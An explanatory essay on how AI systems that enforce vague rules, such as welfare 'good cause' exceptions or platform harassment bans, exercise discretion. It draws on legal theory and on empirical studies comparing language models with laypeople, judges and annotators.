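# How AI agents should use discretion when they enforce vague rules

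## Vague rules and the officials who apply them

An AI enforcer is an AI system that applies someone else's rule to a person's conduct, claim or content, with consequences for that person. Social media companies use such systems to take down posts, and welfare agencies and banks have begun to use them on benefit claims and suspicious payments. The policy owner is the body that wrote the rule and has authority to say what it means. Often the rule does not settle the case at hand, and the enforcer then has discretion, which is room to choose among the outcomes that the rule permits. Human officials have always had such discretion, and legal philosophers, economists and political scientists developed most of the vocabulary for it long before anyone used a language model as an enforcer (a language model is a program, like the one behind ChatGPT, that learns from large amounts of text to interpret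 and produce language).

Each of these three cases involves a vague rule. A social platform bans "harassment", and a user posts a single crude personal insult in reply to a stranger. A welfare agency stops payments to people who miss required appointments unless they had "good cause", and a woman on a benefit misses hers because her car broke down that morning. A bank must report payments that have "no apparent lawful purpose", and it has to decide whether a customer's payment that its software flagged is one of them.

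All three phrases are vague, meaning that nobody can locate their boundaries exactly. An ambiguous term, by contrast, has two or more distinct meanings. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) illustrates vagueness with "tall", which picks out a single property but no particular height, and ambiguity with "harmful", which can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. The paper then uses "ambiguity" for both. Many terms are both vague and ambiguous. "Harassment" may mean a campaign of repeated abuse or any single abusive message, and a platform that picks the second meaning must still decide how abusive a message has to be. A policy owner can remove the ambiguity with one sentence but can only reduce the vagueness.

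### Why rule-makers leave rules vague

One reason is that rule-writers cannot foresee every case. *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (Nay, 2023) compares someone instructing an AI system to the parties to a contract, who cannot list every "if-then" contingency of their future dealings. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo), which compares judging with the training of AI models, quotes the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who said that anyone who tries to regulate the future is handicapped by "relative ignorance of fact" and "relative indeterminacy of aim". The second handicap is deeper. The people who wrote "good cause" may well have thought of cars, but they had probably not decided how much hardship they would accept for the sake of better attendance, and they had no need to decide until a case required it.

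Vague words also help people agree. Legislators who would argue at length over a list of acceptable excuses can quickly vote for "good cause", each with a different list in mind. Gur-Arieh and colleagues warn that a system that later fixes one meaning for such a term can break the coalition that its vagueness held together. Caputo describes a University of Washington project that also seeks agreement, but by collecting judgments on particular cases. Its theory is that people who would never agree on a general principle, or on what it means, can often agree on what to do in a specific case.

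Vague rules are also harder to evade. If a bank had to report only cash deposits above $10,000, customers with something to hide would deposit $9,900. Requiring the bank to report transactions with "no apparent lawful purpose" leaves them no number to stay under, but it also leaves honest customers without a clear limit, which is a real drawback.

### Rules, standards and their price

Lawyers describe this choice as one between rules and standards. A rule, in this narrow sense, has content that its author fixes before a case arises ("60 miles per hour"), while a standard leaves the content to whoever decides the case ("reasonable speed"). People ordinarily call both "rules", which is a problem only when the difference between them is at issue.

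Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treated the choice as a problem in economics. Rules typically cost more to create, because someone has to work out the answers in advance. Standards cost more to use, and two sets of people pay: the individual who wants to know how to act, and the official who judges the act afterwards. It follows that volume matters a great deal. The policy owner pays for drafting once and for application every time, so the extra effort of writing a rule pays for itself after a number of cases equal to

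extra drafting cost ÷ saving per case.

Suppose a precise rule on missed appointments takes an agency 200 hours longer to draft than one that just says "good cause", but saves 15 minutes on every case. The agency breaks even after 800 cases. A large agency would handle that many within weeks, but a village tennis club would never have 800 cases under a rule about "unsporting conduct".

The comparison involves more than the burden on officials. Kaplow points out that people are more likely to comply with a rule when they can easily find out what it requires. But precise rules apply to some cases they shouldn't and miss others they should cover. If an agency excused only illness and required a doctor's note, its rule would be predictable and easy to apply, but it would cut off the woman with the broken car. Kaplow treats the level of detail as a separate question, because both rules and standards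 can be simple or intricate.

### Core, penumbra and discretion

Precise wording also has limits. The standard example is a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into the park, which Hart (1958) imagined in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates, a toy car or an aeroplane. Hart argued that a general word must have some standard instances that nobody doubts, or people could not communicate. The word also has a penumbra of cases outside this "core of settled meaning". These cases share some features with the standard instances and lack others. Logic cannot decide them, because a deduction would need a premise about whether roller skates, for example, count as vehicles for the purpose of this rule, and that premise is missing. Hart concluded that someone has to take responsibility for the classification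 and for its practical consequences.

Lon Fuller, an American legal theorist, replied to Hart in the same journal in the same year. He asked whether the rule would stop citizens from setting up a military truck in the park, in perfect working order, as a war memorial. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, calls the exchange a landmark of modern jurisprudence and explains that Fuller would have had little quarrel with the penumbra, but used the truck to challenge the core. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary talk, yet on Fuller's view nobody can tell whether the rule covers it without knowing what the rule is for. If Hart is right, an enforcer can decide most cases from the wording and keep its judgment for the edges, but if Fuller is right, any case might require it to consider the rule's purpose. Lawyers have developed rival methods of interpretation from these two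 positions.

In *The Model of Rules*, Hart's best-known critic, Dworkin (1967), thought that people confused several meanings of "discretion." Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain the differences with Dworkin's example of a sergeant. A sergeant ordered to form a team of the most experienced soldiers must use judgment, since experience has no agreed measure, but the order still sets a standard that the sergeant can fail to meet. Dworkin called this a weak sense of discretion. He also used "weak" for the discretion of a baseball umpire whose call nobody can overturn, although the umpire can be mistaken too. A sergeant told only to "pick five men" has strong discretion, because the order contains no standard for the choice. Dworkin denied that judges have strong discretion in hard cases, because he thought legal principles still bind them when no rule settles the case.

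These distinctions apply to software with little adjustment. An AI enforcer that decides whether a breakdown is "good cause" needs judgment, but its decision is final only if no one reviews it. It would have strong discretion only if the agency had told it to excuse whomever it liked. No agency does that, so the vagueness of a rule does not excuse a bad decision.

### From the front desk to the system

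Most people encounter vague rules in a welfare office or at the side of a road, not before a judge, who decides few cases and gives written reasons. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, Lipsky (1980) called teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others "street-level bureaucrats" because they deal directly with the public and have wide discretion over benefits and sanctions. His main claim was that their decisions, their routines and the devices they invent to cope with pressure "effectively become the public policies they carry out". If the clerks in an agency regularly accept car trouble as an excuse, the agency has an exception for car trouble, even if its manual doesn't list one. One of Lipsky's examples is a prison guard who treats what is more or less a dirty look as "silent insolence" and files a report on the inmate.

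More rules would not have solved this. Lipsky observed that welfare regulations were already encyclopedic and constantly changing, so workers could enforce them only selectively. Some situations are too complicated for a programmed format. Others call for a response to the particular person, because the public wants officials to be compassionate and flexible as well as impartial. Lipsky wrote that society was not prepared to hand decisions about people over to "machines and programmed formats". Reformers alternate between restricting discretion to make officials more impartial and widening it to let them be more compassionate and flexible. Heavy caseloads also push workers into shortcuts and stereotypes.

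*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how two Dutch agencies computerised over several decades. In the early days of student grants, officials estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and gave women less than men, reasoning that women could sew their own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone with a car could pay for a degree. Computers were introduced in the 1960s, at first to store records and print letters. But automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, and by the early 1980s the official did little more than press a button to accept the computer's proposal. After a new law in 1986, the computer made the decisions, and a person assessed an application only if the student objected.

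Dutch officials lost discretion over speeding fines in the same way. A police officer who stopped a driver could once choose between a warning and a ticket, and a prosecutor could lower the fine if a road sign had been missing. From 1990 the Netherlands handled these offences under administrative law, using cameras, a central computer and a fixed fine for each level of excess speed, so a missing sign no longer affected the amount.

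Bovens and Zouridis credit these changes with removing a good deal of arbitrary power, but their more lasting point is that discretion had moved. System designers and legal specialists who never saw an applicant now decided how to define the vague terms, and their choices applied to every student, whereas an official had decided for one student at a time. In one instance, the administrative court rejected the interpretation of the travel-expense rules that designers had built into an algorithm. Even apparently exact rules leave such choices open. Nay cites a 2013 experiment in which 52 programmers each automated simple speed limits. When run on the same driving data, their programs differed significantly in the number and type of tickets they issued.

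Later work both supports and complicates this account. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reports that by 2014 computers made 77 percent of Dutch child-benefit decisions and settled about 90 percent of the 11 million tax returns that citizens file each year. But it also cites research in which inspectors found ways to protect their discretion, and a study of two Dutch cases which found that much front-line discretion remained but was hidden from view. People still exercise some discretion in how they enter the facts.

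### What language models change

This older kind of automation could apply only explicit rules. Bovens and Zouridis noted that law with an if/then structure translates easily into decision trees, while law that merely lists interests for an official to weigh does not. A designer who wanted to automate "good cause" had to replace it with a list of accepted reasons, such as illness, bereavement and jury service, and a breakdown counted only if it was on the list.

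The agency can give a language model the words "good cause" and the claimant's letter, without a list of accepted reasons, and the model will return an answer even if nobody anticipated the claimant's reason. Nay tested an early form of this ability on fiduciary duty, which requires someone managing another person's affairs to act in that person's interest. On questions drawn from US court opinions, a 2020 model scored 27 percent, worse than chance, and the newest model available in January 2023 scored 78 percent. Those models are long obsolete. Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that an Iowa school district used ChatGPT as early as 2023 to screen its library catalogue for books depicting "sex acts", which state law had banned from school libraries.

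This changes Kaplow's calculation. If a model can apply "good cause" so quickly that a precise rule would save one minute per case instead of 15, the agency in the earlier example breaks even at 12,000 cases instead of 800. Policy owners will have less reason to write precise rules. The agency gets the saving, but a claimant whose car breaks down still has to guess that morning whether the breakdown will count as good cause.

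Discretion moves again when a language model applies the rule. The Dutch designers made their choices in advance, in code that a court could test against the law. A language model decides what the term means during the case, and its reading depends partly on training by a company that may have no connection with the policy owner. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe this as a shift of interpretive authority away from publicly accountable people. They add that institutions usually settle meanings through procedures with traceable reasons and identifiable authors, and that a model's answer typically lacks both. Their argument is conceptual, supported by examples. Finding out how models behave when nobody tells them how to read a vague term requires experiments.

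### Three demands that can collide

Any person or machine that enforces a vague rule owes the people under it a justifiable reading of the rule. The enforcer also owes them consistency, which means giving the same answer in cases that are alike in every way that matters under the rule. Some cases call for escalation, which means passing the case, or the question it raises, to a human with authority to decide it.

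These demands conflict in the case of the woman whose car broke down. Suppose that over the past month the agency's AI enforcer has refused 30 claimants whose cars also broke down, reasoning that they could have phoned. She didn't phone either, but her letter draws attention to a point the enforcer overlooked in the earlier cases. The agency wrote the exception to protect people who were trying to attend, and failing to phone is weak evidence that someone wasn't trying. On this better reading, she had good cause. If the enforcer adopts it, she keeps her benefit even though 30 people in the same position lost theirs. If it keeps to the old reading, it treats her like the others but cuts off her benefit for a reason it can no longer defend.

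Escalation may solve the problem, because an official with the right authority could settle what "good cause" means and reopen the 30 refusals, which the AI enforcer probably cannot do on its own. But the official has a queue, and the claimant may have no income while she waits. If the enforcer sends each breakdown to whichever official is free, some will excuse the missed call and others will not, as with the clerks Lipsky described.

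## What language models do with a vague rule by default

A language model that receives no guidance on what "good cause" means will still interpret it in some way. Researchers have studied these default interpretations mainly by comparing models' answers with earlier answers to the same problems from laypeople, federal judges, criminal courts, or the annotators whose preferences help train AI systems.

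### Wording and purpose

Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, tested whether models respond to a rule's text and purpose as people do. They used short stories in sets of four. In one set, a restaurant forbids dogs because noisy pets disturb the customers. Vicky brings a noisy dog, which violates both the text and the purpose of the rule. Josh brings a friend and no animal, which violates neither. Louis, who has a disability, brings a well-behaved service dog, which violates only the text. Paula brings a squawking parrot, which violates only the purpose. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that each person broke the rule. Other sets dealt with wearing shoes in an apartment, shooting wild animals, and Hart's rule against vehicles in the park.

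Older versions of these stories had been online for years, so a model might have memorised people's usual answers. For the first of five experiments, Nunes and colleagues therefore wrote a matching set and kept it offline until after the models' training data ended. They collected ratings from 115 people and from 240 runs each of GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro and Llama 3.2. Text and purpose both affected every model's ratings, on old and new stories alike. Among people, violating the text raised the rating by about 3.1 points on the old stories and 2.8 on the new ones. The researchers had publicly predicted that there would be no such drop, because they had designed the two sets to match. All four models showed the drop too. Something unidentified in the new stories makes the wording count for slightly less, and memorised answers can't easily explain why the models responded to it as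 people did.

The second experiment used newer, cheaper models that an agency might run on thousands of cases. The researchers also varied details that should not affect the ratings, using four versions of the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before its task) and reversing the rating scale. Across all these conditions, the models' average ratings correlated with the human averages at a median of 0.91, where 1 is a perfect match, and never below 0.77. The rule's text had roughly twice as much effect on the ratings as its purpose did.

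Despite the high correlations, the models differed widely in the third experiment, which allowed only yes or no answers. When someone had violated only the rule's text, Claude 3 Opus answered that the rule was broken in 89 to 98 percent of cases, depending on the instructions, and Gemini Pro did so in 54 to 70 percent. When someone had violated only the rule's purpose, Claude answered that it was broken in 18 to 24 percent of cases and Gemini in 46 to 49 percent. A person in Louis's position would almost always lose if Claude decided the case but would have a fair chance with Gemini. An agency that picks one of these models is also choosing how literally its rules will be applied, probably without knowing it.

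The instructions that changed those figures were about response time. People give more weight to a rule's purpose when they must answer within four seconds, and more to its text when they must wait 15 seconds. A model that reads "you will only have 4 seconds to answer" gets no less computing time, so it should ignore the remark. GPT-4o and Llama ignored it, but Claude and Gemini did not. The four smaller models in the fourth experiment also responded to it, two by shifting in the same direction as people and two in other ways. These effects were much less stable than those of text and purpose. Still, an agency deciding whether a claimant had good cause would not want an irrelevant remark about response time to influence the answer.

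In the last experiment, Nunes and colleagues varied how much reasoning newer models did before they answered. For most, including GPT-5.5, this made no detectable difference, but Claude Sonnet 5 gave the text somewhat less weight as its reasoning effort rose. The researchers also read a small sample of the models' written reasoning. It tended to rely on the rule's text, even in cases like the parrot's, and seldom mentioned the purpose, although the purpose affected the answers. This suggests that a model's stated reasons may not fully show how it reads a rule.

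These results are some evidence against the old view that machines can follow the letter of a rule but not its spirit. They tell us less about how models handle vague rules. In the stories, a clear word conflicts with a stated purpose, as in Lon Fuller's problem of the truck on the pedestal. A service dog is clearly a dog, but the meaning of "good cause" is unclear, and the phrase rarely comes with a statement of the agency's purpose. Agreement with laypeople is also a modest standard, because a restaurant may be required to admit service dogs however most people interpret the notice on its door.

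### Models against federal judges

Lawyers would object that applying a rule to a real dispute takes training, so *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) compared GPT-4o with professionals. It reused an experiment from *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought* (Spamann and Kloehn, 2016), in which 32 US federal judges each spent 55 minutes on a lightly altered appeal from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The experiment varied whether precedent supported the lower court's decision and whether the papers presented the defendant sympathetically. Only the precedent was legally relevant, and law professors predicted that it would matter more, but the judges were influenced more by how the defendant was presented.

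GPT-4o followed the precedent and ignored the sympathetic details, as law students had done in the same experiment, whereas judges had done the reverse. Posner and Saran tried several ways of prompting the model to decide more like a judge, and none worked. They call GPT-4o a formalist, meaning a judge who decides only from legal rules.

They mean this as a criticism. They argue that human judges' apparent weakness is a strength, because judges can depart from a rule when following it would produce a bad outcome, and that a model that decides like a student must be worse than a professional unless students make better judges. Cynthia Norton, a US bankruptcy judge, quotes this argument with some amusement. The argument is too hasty, because experience on the bench may teach bad habits as well as judgment, and the experimenters had deliberately chosen personal details with no bearing on the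 appeal. A claimant with a strong case but an unappealing way of writing would be better off with the formalist.

A second paper by the same two researchers, *Silicon Formalism*, reuses an experiment that Klerman and Spamann (2022) ran on 61 federal judges in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*. Two people who live in the same state have a car accident in another, and a court in a third state has to decide which state's law governs the claim. Some participants decided the case as Wyoming judges, under a rule that applies the law of the place of the accident. Others decided it as South Dakota judges, under a standard that applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. The accident happened in either Kansas or Nebraska, and both parties lived in the other, so the rule led to the law of one state and the standard, on its usual reading, to the law of the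 other.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro gave the legally correct answer every time, though some other models did not. The judges were correct 52 percent of the time, about the same as random guessing between the two possible answers.

*Silicon Formalism* keeps the original definition of an error as a departure from the law. That definition is easy to apply to Wyoming's rule, because a judge who applies Kansas law to an accident in Nebraska has made a mistake. It is harder to apply to South Dakota's standard, which tells the judge to weigh the connections between each state and the dispute. A judge who gives most weight to the place of the accident has arguably used the discretion that the standard provides, but the decision still counts as an error, as the paper concedes. A perfect score under the standard therefore means that GPT-5 always gave the reading the researchers had marked as right. Such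 a case may well have a right answer on Dworkin's view, but someone has to argue for it.

In *Law Matters Less Than We Thought*, a short account of the experiment, Spamann and Klerman (2023) report that judges who had to apply the standard tended to decide as the place-of-accident rule would have. They showed no bias towards the more sympathetic party. Many of them seem to have fallen back on that older, simpler rule, so the original data don't support the conclusion that they were wisely tempering the law with the flexibility that defenders of human discretion have in mind.

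Posner has since suggested that models turn out as formalists because they learn from the "official story" of law, the formal reasoning in published opinions, and have no access to the motives and pressures behind it. He said this in an April 2026 lecture, described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* Nobody has tested his explanation directly. If he is right, a model trained on manuals to enforce street-level rules would not know about an exception, such as one for car trouble, that exists only in the clerks' habits. The agency might welcome that, or it might find that its rule is intolerable without the exception.

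### Which way the misses lean

Criminal sentencing gives a model far more room for discretion than a choice between two states, because the same charge can lead to probation or to years in prison. *JusticeAxis* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 256 criminal cases from 18 countries, with recordings and written evidence. Law professors and practising lawyers wrote three judgments for each case. One is the judgment the court gave. Another applies the statute to the facts regardless of the circumstances. The third relies on the story of the case and gives unsupported legal grounds. The design draws on Dworkin's picture of discretion as an open area inside a belt of restrictions, in which a judge can go wrong by exceeding the restrictions or by failing to use the discretion they leave.

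The scoring compares outcomes. It assigns a model's judgment to whichever of the three is closest in disposition (prison or probation, say) and length of sentence. A judgment closest to the court's is a hit, and any other is a miss. The polarity score then gives the direction of the misses:

polarity = (misses nearest the rigid judgment − misses nearest the unsupported one) ÷ all misses.

A model scores +1 if all its misses match the statute's default outcome and −1 if they all lean towards unsupported grounds. Tu and colleagues evaluated seven stand-alone models on 128 of the cases. Their percentages convert to the following counts.

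| Model | Misses | Nearest the statutory default | Nearest unsupported grounds | Polarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 8 | 7 | 1 | +0.75 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12 | 7 | 5 | +0.17 |
| Grok 4.6 | 13 | 10 | 3 | +0.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 15 | 5 | +0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43 | 15 | 28 | −0.30 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 58 | 19 | 39 | −0.34 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 84 | 26 | 58 | −0.38 |

The first four are commercial models, and their errors lean towards the statute. The last three are open-weight models, which anyone can download, and their errors lean towards unsupported grounds. Tu and colleagues conclude that the direction of the errors changes with scale.

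The evidence that the best models lean towards the statute comes from very few cases. GPT-5.6 has the highest polarity in the table, 0.75, but it missed only eight times. If one of its seven rigid misses had gone the other way, its score would have been 0.50. Gemini's score has a margin of error of ±0.49, so its misses may not lean in either direction. Of the four commercial models' 53 misses, 39 were towards the statute. That makes a general lean believable, although the models all worked on the same cases and may have missed the same ones.

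Stronger models were too rigid less often, although their polarity scores can make them look more rigid. GPT-5.6 fell back on the statutory default seven times and Gemma 26 times. The commercial models made fewer mistakes of both kinds, but the drop was much larger for unsupported grounds, so most of their remaining mistakes come from being too rigid. A policy owner who wants to know how often a model will be too rigid should use the third column of the table, not the last.

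The labels can also be misleading because the benchmark scores only outcomes. A model could reason carefully from the statute to a lenient sentence, and its judgment would still count as ungrounded if the lawyers' unsupported version happened to end in a similar sentence. The benchmark also treats the court's decision as the right one, though another court might have decided differently.

A model's lean is not fixed, either. When Tu and colleagues had the same Qwen model reason in syllogisms, from the statute through the facts to a conclusion, its misses fell from 58 to 41 and its polarity rose from −0.34 to +0.12. Prompting therefore made this model more literal, but Posner and Saran could not use it to make another model less literal. Two examples are limited evidence, but a policy owner who hopes to make a formalist model more flexible through prompting should test whether it works.

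### Choosing a meaning silently

All of this scoring measures the answer a model gives, not whether the model treated the question as open. Gur-Arieh and colleagues coined "ambiguity collapse" for cases in which a model settles on one of several legitimate readings of an ambiguous or vague term, bypassing the argument and negotiation through which people normally decide what such terms mean.

One example comes from a US insurance dispute that depended on whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". Judge Kevin Newsom consulted ChatGPT about the word's ordinary meaning, which could be making the grounds look better, looking after plants, or altering the land in any way. ChatGPT gave an unqualified yes with a tidy explanation, but answered no under other prompts. A judge who reached either conclusion would be expected to set out the rival definitions and defend a choice,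 and a later court could then challenge the reasoning.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues distinguish two things that the reader of an answer may never learn. One is that other meanings were possible. The other is that the case was borderline, because a plain yes or no looks the same whether the question was easy or nearly impossible. Explicit definitions help more with the first problem than the second, because a defined term still has borderline cases.

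The first experiment by Nunes and colleagues bears on the second loss. People's ratings of the same story had an average standard deviation of 1.16 points, compared with less than 0.6 for GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, even though the researchers had adjusted each model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its answers are, to match the human spread. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers*, the sentences that GPT, Gemini and Claude gave defendants in two fictional cases also varied much less than those of 123 retired judges.

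This consistency isn't a defect in itself. One model answering 240 times is more like one person answering 240 times than like 240 people, and most people would answer consistently. But an agency that replaces 200 clerks with one model replaces many people's judgments with a single one. When clerks split evenly over car trouble, a supervisor who reads their decisions can see that the rule is unclear, but if the model refuses every such claim, the rule appears to be working.

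Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models often have to choose one meaning to be useful, and they object only when the choice causes one of the harms they list. An AI enforcer has to choose in nearly every case, because it must decide whether a post stays up or comes down. It can't leave the meaning of "good cause" open when it has to decide whether the woman whose car broke down gets her money.

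An enforcer can state which reading of a vague rule it applied. For example, it could record that it removed a post because it took "harassment" to include a single message, and that the post would have stayed up if the word required a campaign. The policy owner could then correct the reading, and the user would know what to appeal against. Current practice makes this harder. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that training favours confident answers over hedged ones, and that in many deployments the model is asked only for a label, which leaves it no place to record doubt.

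Gur-Arieh and colleagues' position is harder to accept when they discuss agreement between models. Different models already work with different implicit definitions of "hate speech", but Gur-Arieh and colleagues think convergence could be worse, since it would create the illusion that a contested term has only one correct reading. That is a reasonable fear about public debate, but people who live under a rule also have an interest in knowing in advance what it requires. A claimant gains little from a plurality of meanings if she can't tell which one the agency will apply to her. A single reading serves her well if the agency publishes it and had the authority to choose it.

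### Setting one principle against another

Other policies are vague because they list several broad principles without ranking them. A platform may promise both to protect users from abuse and to protect free expression, and these principles conflict when someone posts a crude insult. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) measures how people and models handle such conflicts. It uses data from chatbot training, in which annotators choose the better of two replies to a user, and calls the annotators' room for choice "alignment discretion". The task resembles enforcement because it requires applying broad principles to particular cases, although nobody's benefit depends on the result.

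Buyl and colleagues took two public collections of human judgments, HH-RLHF from the AI company Anthropic and PKU-SafeRLHF from Peking University, and a list of 21 principles such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty". For every pair of replies, GPT-4o judged which reply each principle favoured, if any. Each pair then falls under one of three headings:

- Consensus: at least one principle favours a reply, and none favours the other. Asked whom to call in an emergency, "911" beats "the emergency telephone number".
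- Conflict: at least two principles disagree. For a headache, "take an aspirin" is more helpful, while "see a doctor" does better at referring people to experts.
- Indifference: no principle favours either reply.

The 21 principles agreed on 51 percent of the pairs in the Anthropic collection and 39 percent in the Peking one. They conflicted on 16 and 14 percent, and were indifferent on the remaining 33 and 47 percent. They therefore left about half of the decisions in the first collection and 61 percent in the second to the annotator, mostly because of indifference rather than conflict.

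One of the paper's metrics, arbitrariness, is the share of consensus cases in which an annotator with a preference chose the reply that the principles opposed. The human annotators did so in 29 percent of cases in the Anthropic collection and 14 percent in the Peking collection. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 9 and 7 percent, and a small Llama model in 66 and 48 percent. GPT-4o stayed below 1 percent, but its choices were compared with its own judgments of what the principles opposed. The human figures are doubtful because they rely on those judgments too. Deciding whether a reply violates "reject cruelty" also takes discretion, as Buyl and colleagues acknowledge, so some of the people who look arbitrary may have disagreed with GPT-4o about what counts as cruelty.

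To analyse the conflicts, they calculated how often an annotator sided with one principle over another and turned the results into a weight for each principle, much as chess ratings turn wins and losses into a number per player. If two principles have weights *a* and *b*, the probability that the annotator sides with the first is

1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − b)).

Equal weights give 50 percent, and a lead of two points gives 88 percent. The weights yield a ranking of the principles. The last metric, discrepancy, is the share of pairs of principles that two annotators rank in opposite orders. It is 0 percent for identical rankings, around 50 percent for unrelated ones, and 100 percent for exactly reversed ones.

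On the Anthropic collection, GPT-4o had a discrepancy of 35 percent with the human annotators, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37 percent and DeepSeek-V3 53 percent. The collection's 21 principles form 210 pairs, so GPT-4o ordered roughly 74 pairs differently from the humans. The humans gave the highest priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty, while all three models tended to put support for democracy, human rights and respect for non-Western views near the top. On the Peking collection, the models' discrepancies were smaller, between 16 and 25 percent.

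These models date from 2024, and their successors may rank the principles differently. The human baseline is also less reliable than it looks. In the Peking collection, annotators also marked separately which reply was more helpful and which was safer. The ranking implied by their safety answers differed from the ranking implied by their general preference by 32 percent, which is more than any of the three large models differed from the general preference ranking. So a 25 percent gap between a model and "human judgment" means little.

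Training language models on human judgments did not reliably give them the humans' priorities. Buyl and colleagues first trained reward models, which learn to score replies as the annotators would. These came fairly close to the human ranking, with discrepancies of 14 to 21 percent. They then used the reward models to train two small language models. Neither model's priorities moved closer to the humans', and the Llama model's discrepancy on the Anthropic collection rose from 69 to 71 percent. A policy owner who lists principles and supplies thousands of examples of how people balance them may still get an enforcer that ranks them in an order nobody chose.

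## Choosing a reading and rewriting the rule

A policy owner that dislikes a model's default reading of a vague rule can either prescribe an interpretive strategy, a stated method of reading the rule, or rewrite the rule to allow fewer readings. Courts and legislatures have long used both, and researchers have recently tried both on language models.

### Text, purpose and canons

A textualist interprets a rule by what its words would mean to a reasonable reader, not by the rule-maker's goal. A purposivist asks what problem the rule-maker wanted to solve and prefers the reading that solves it.

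Sometimes neither method is needed because a higher-ranking rule settles the case. In the United States, federal law prevails over conflicting state law. Similarly, a statute that requires restaurants to admit service dogs prevails over a "no dogs" notice on the door, so Louis, the man with the service dog, gets his table whatever the owner meant by the notice.

Lawyers also use canons of construction, which are rules of thumb for reading legal documents. Antonin Scalia, a justice of the US Supreme Court, and the lexicographer Bryan Garner collected dozens of them in *Reading Law* (2012). *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) adapts some of these canons into instructions for language models, and several are relevant to the case of the woman whose car broke down.

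Suppose the agency's manual defines good cause as "illness, bereavement or jury service". Under the negative-implication canon, a list excludes whatever it leaves out, so a breakdown doesn't count. If the manual has only the words "good cause", the general-terms canon gives those words their full general meaning, and under the omitted-case canon the enforcer can't add a duty to phone that the text neither states nor implies. If the manual requires "good cause and prompt notice", every word is presumed to add something under the surplusage canon, so good cause can't already include prompt notice.

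Canons can also conflict. If the manual reads "good cause, for example illness, bereavement or jury service", one enforcer will stress the general words and excuse the breakdown, and another will stress the examples and refuse it. An enforcer that is allowed to choose its canon after seeing the case can justify either result.

### Who bears the doubt

When every method leaves the question open, a tie-breaker can settle it by deciding which side gets the benefit of the doubt. Under the rule of lenity, a court that can't resolve the meaning of a criminal statute reads it in the defendant's favour. Courts read an unclear contract term against the party that drafted it, since that party could have written it more clearly. In the insurance dispute over the trampoline, this would favour the policyholder if "landscaping" really were unclear. Both tie-breakers address doubt about what the words mean,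 so neither can settle whether the woman's car broke down at all, which is a question of evidence.

Under the more drastic void-for-vagueness doctrine, US courts refuse to enforce a law so unclear that people cannot tell what it forbids and officials can apply it as they please. In 1971 the Supreme Court struck down a Cincinnati ordinance against "annoying" assemblies on this ground. An AI enforcer has no authority to strike down its employer's rule, but a policy owner can apply the same test before putting a rule into use.

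The order in which an enforcer uses these methods can decide the case. Suppose the rule has only the words "good cause", and no bus runs near the woman's home. In ordinary English, a breakdown that morning is a good reason for missing an appointment. The exception is meant to protect people who tried to attend, as she did. She has good cause under both the text and the purpose of the rule, so the enforcer has no doubt left to resolve with a tie-breaker.

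Now suppose a bus would have brought her to the office 40 minutes late, and she went home instead. The text no longer helps much, because competent English speakers would disagree about whether that is good cause. The rule's purpose counts against her, since someone who was trying would probably have caught the bus. An enforcer that goes straight from the text to a tie-breaker in the claimant's favour will pay her. One that considers the purpose first will have little doubt left for the tie-breaker to resolve, and will refuse. Both enforcers accept the same three methods and disagree only about their order.

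Under the closed list of illness, bereavement and jury service, the text and purpose conflict the other way. Having no bus available isn't on the list, so the claimant isn't excused under the text, even though excusing her would serve the rule's purpose. A tie-breaker helps only if the agency counts a conflict between text and purpose as doubt, and most people who write tie-breakers don't say whether they do. The agency could also resolve doubt against the claimant because she is asking for an exception. So an instruction to "consider the text, the purpose and fairness to the claimant" leaves the AI enforcer with most of the discretion it had before.

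### How often models disagree

He and colleagues measured this discretion by asking several models to apply the same rules to the same material. They were interested in Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method in which a model criticises and compares answers using written principles. They took 56 principles from the constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2023 and rephrased each as a duty, such as "Your response must demonstrate caution and conservative judgment."

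He and colleagues used five open-weight models (two Qwen, two Gemma and one Llama) as judges. The main test set was 5,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. For each conversation, a judge answered yes or no to whether the chatbot's reply complied with the rule, without giving reasons. To save computation, the researchers applied all 56 rules to 1,000 of the conversations and only the five most disputed rules to the full set.

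Their measure of disagreement is Shannon entropy, which comes from information theory. If a share *p* of the judges answers yes, the entropy for that conversation is

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

Entropy is 0 bits when all the judges agree and 1 bit when they split evenly. For a 3 to 2 split, *p* is 0.6, and the sum is 0.6 × 0.737 + 0.4 × 1.322, or 0.97 bits. A 4 to 1 split gives 0.72 bits. Entropy does not depend on which side won, so it is the same whether all five judges pass a reply or all five fail it.

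On 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations. The judges disagreed most about a duty to "clearly recognize" a right to equality and fair treatment, splitting on 94 percent of conversations with an average entropy of 0.81. Together, these figures imply a 3 to 2 split on roughly half of all conversations. The judges split on only 21 percent of conversations when applying a duty to respect freedom of thought and expression.

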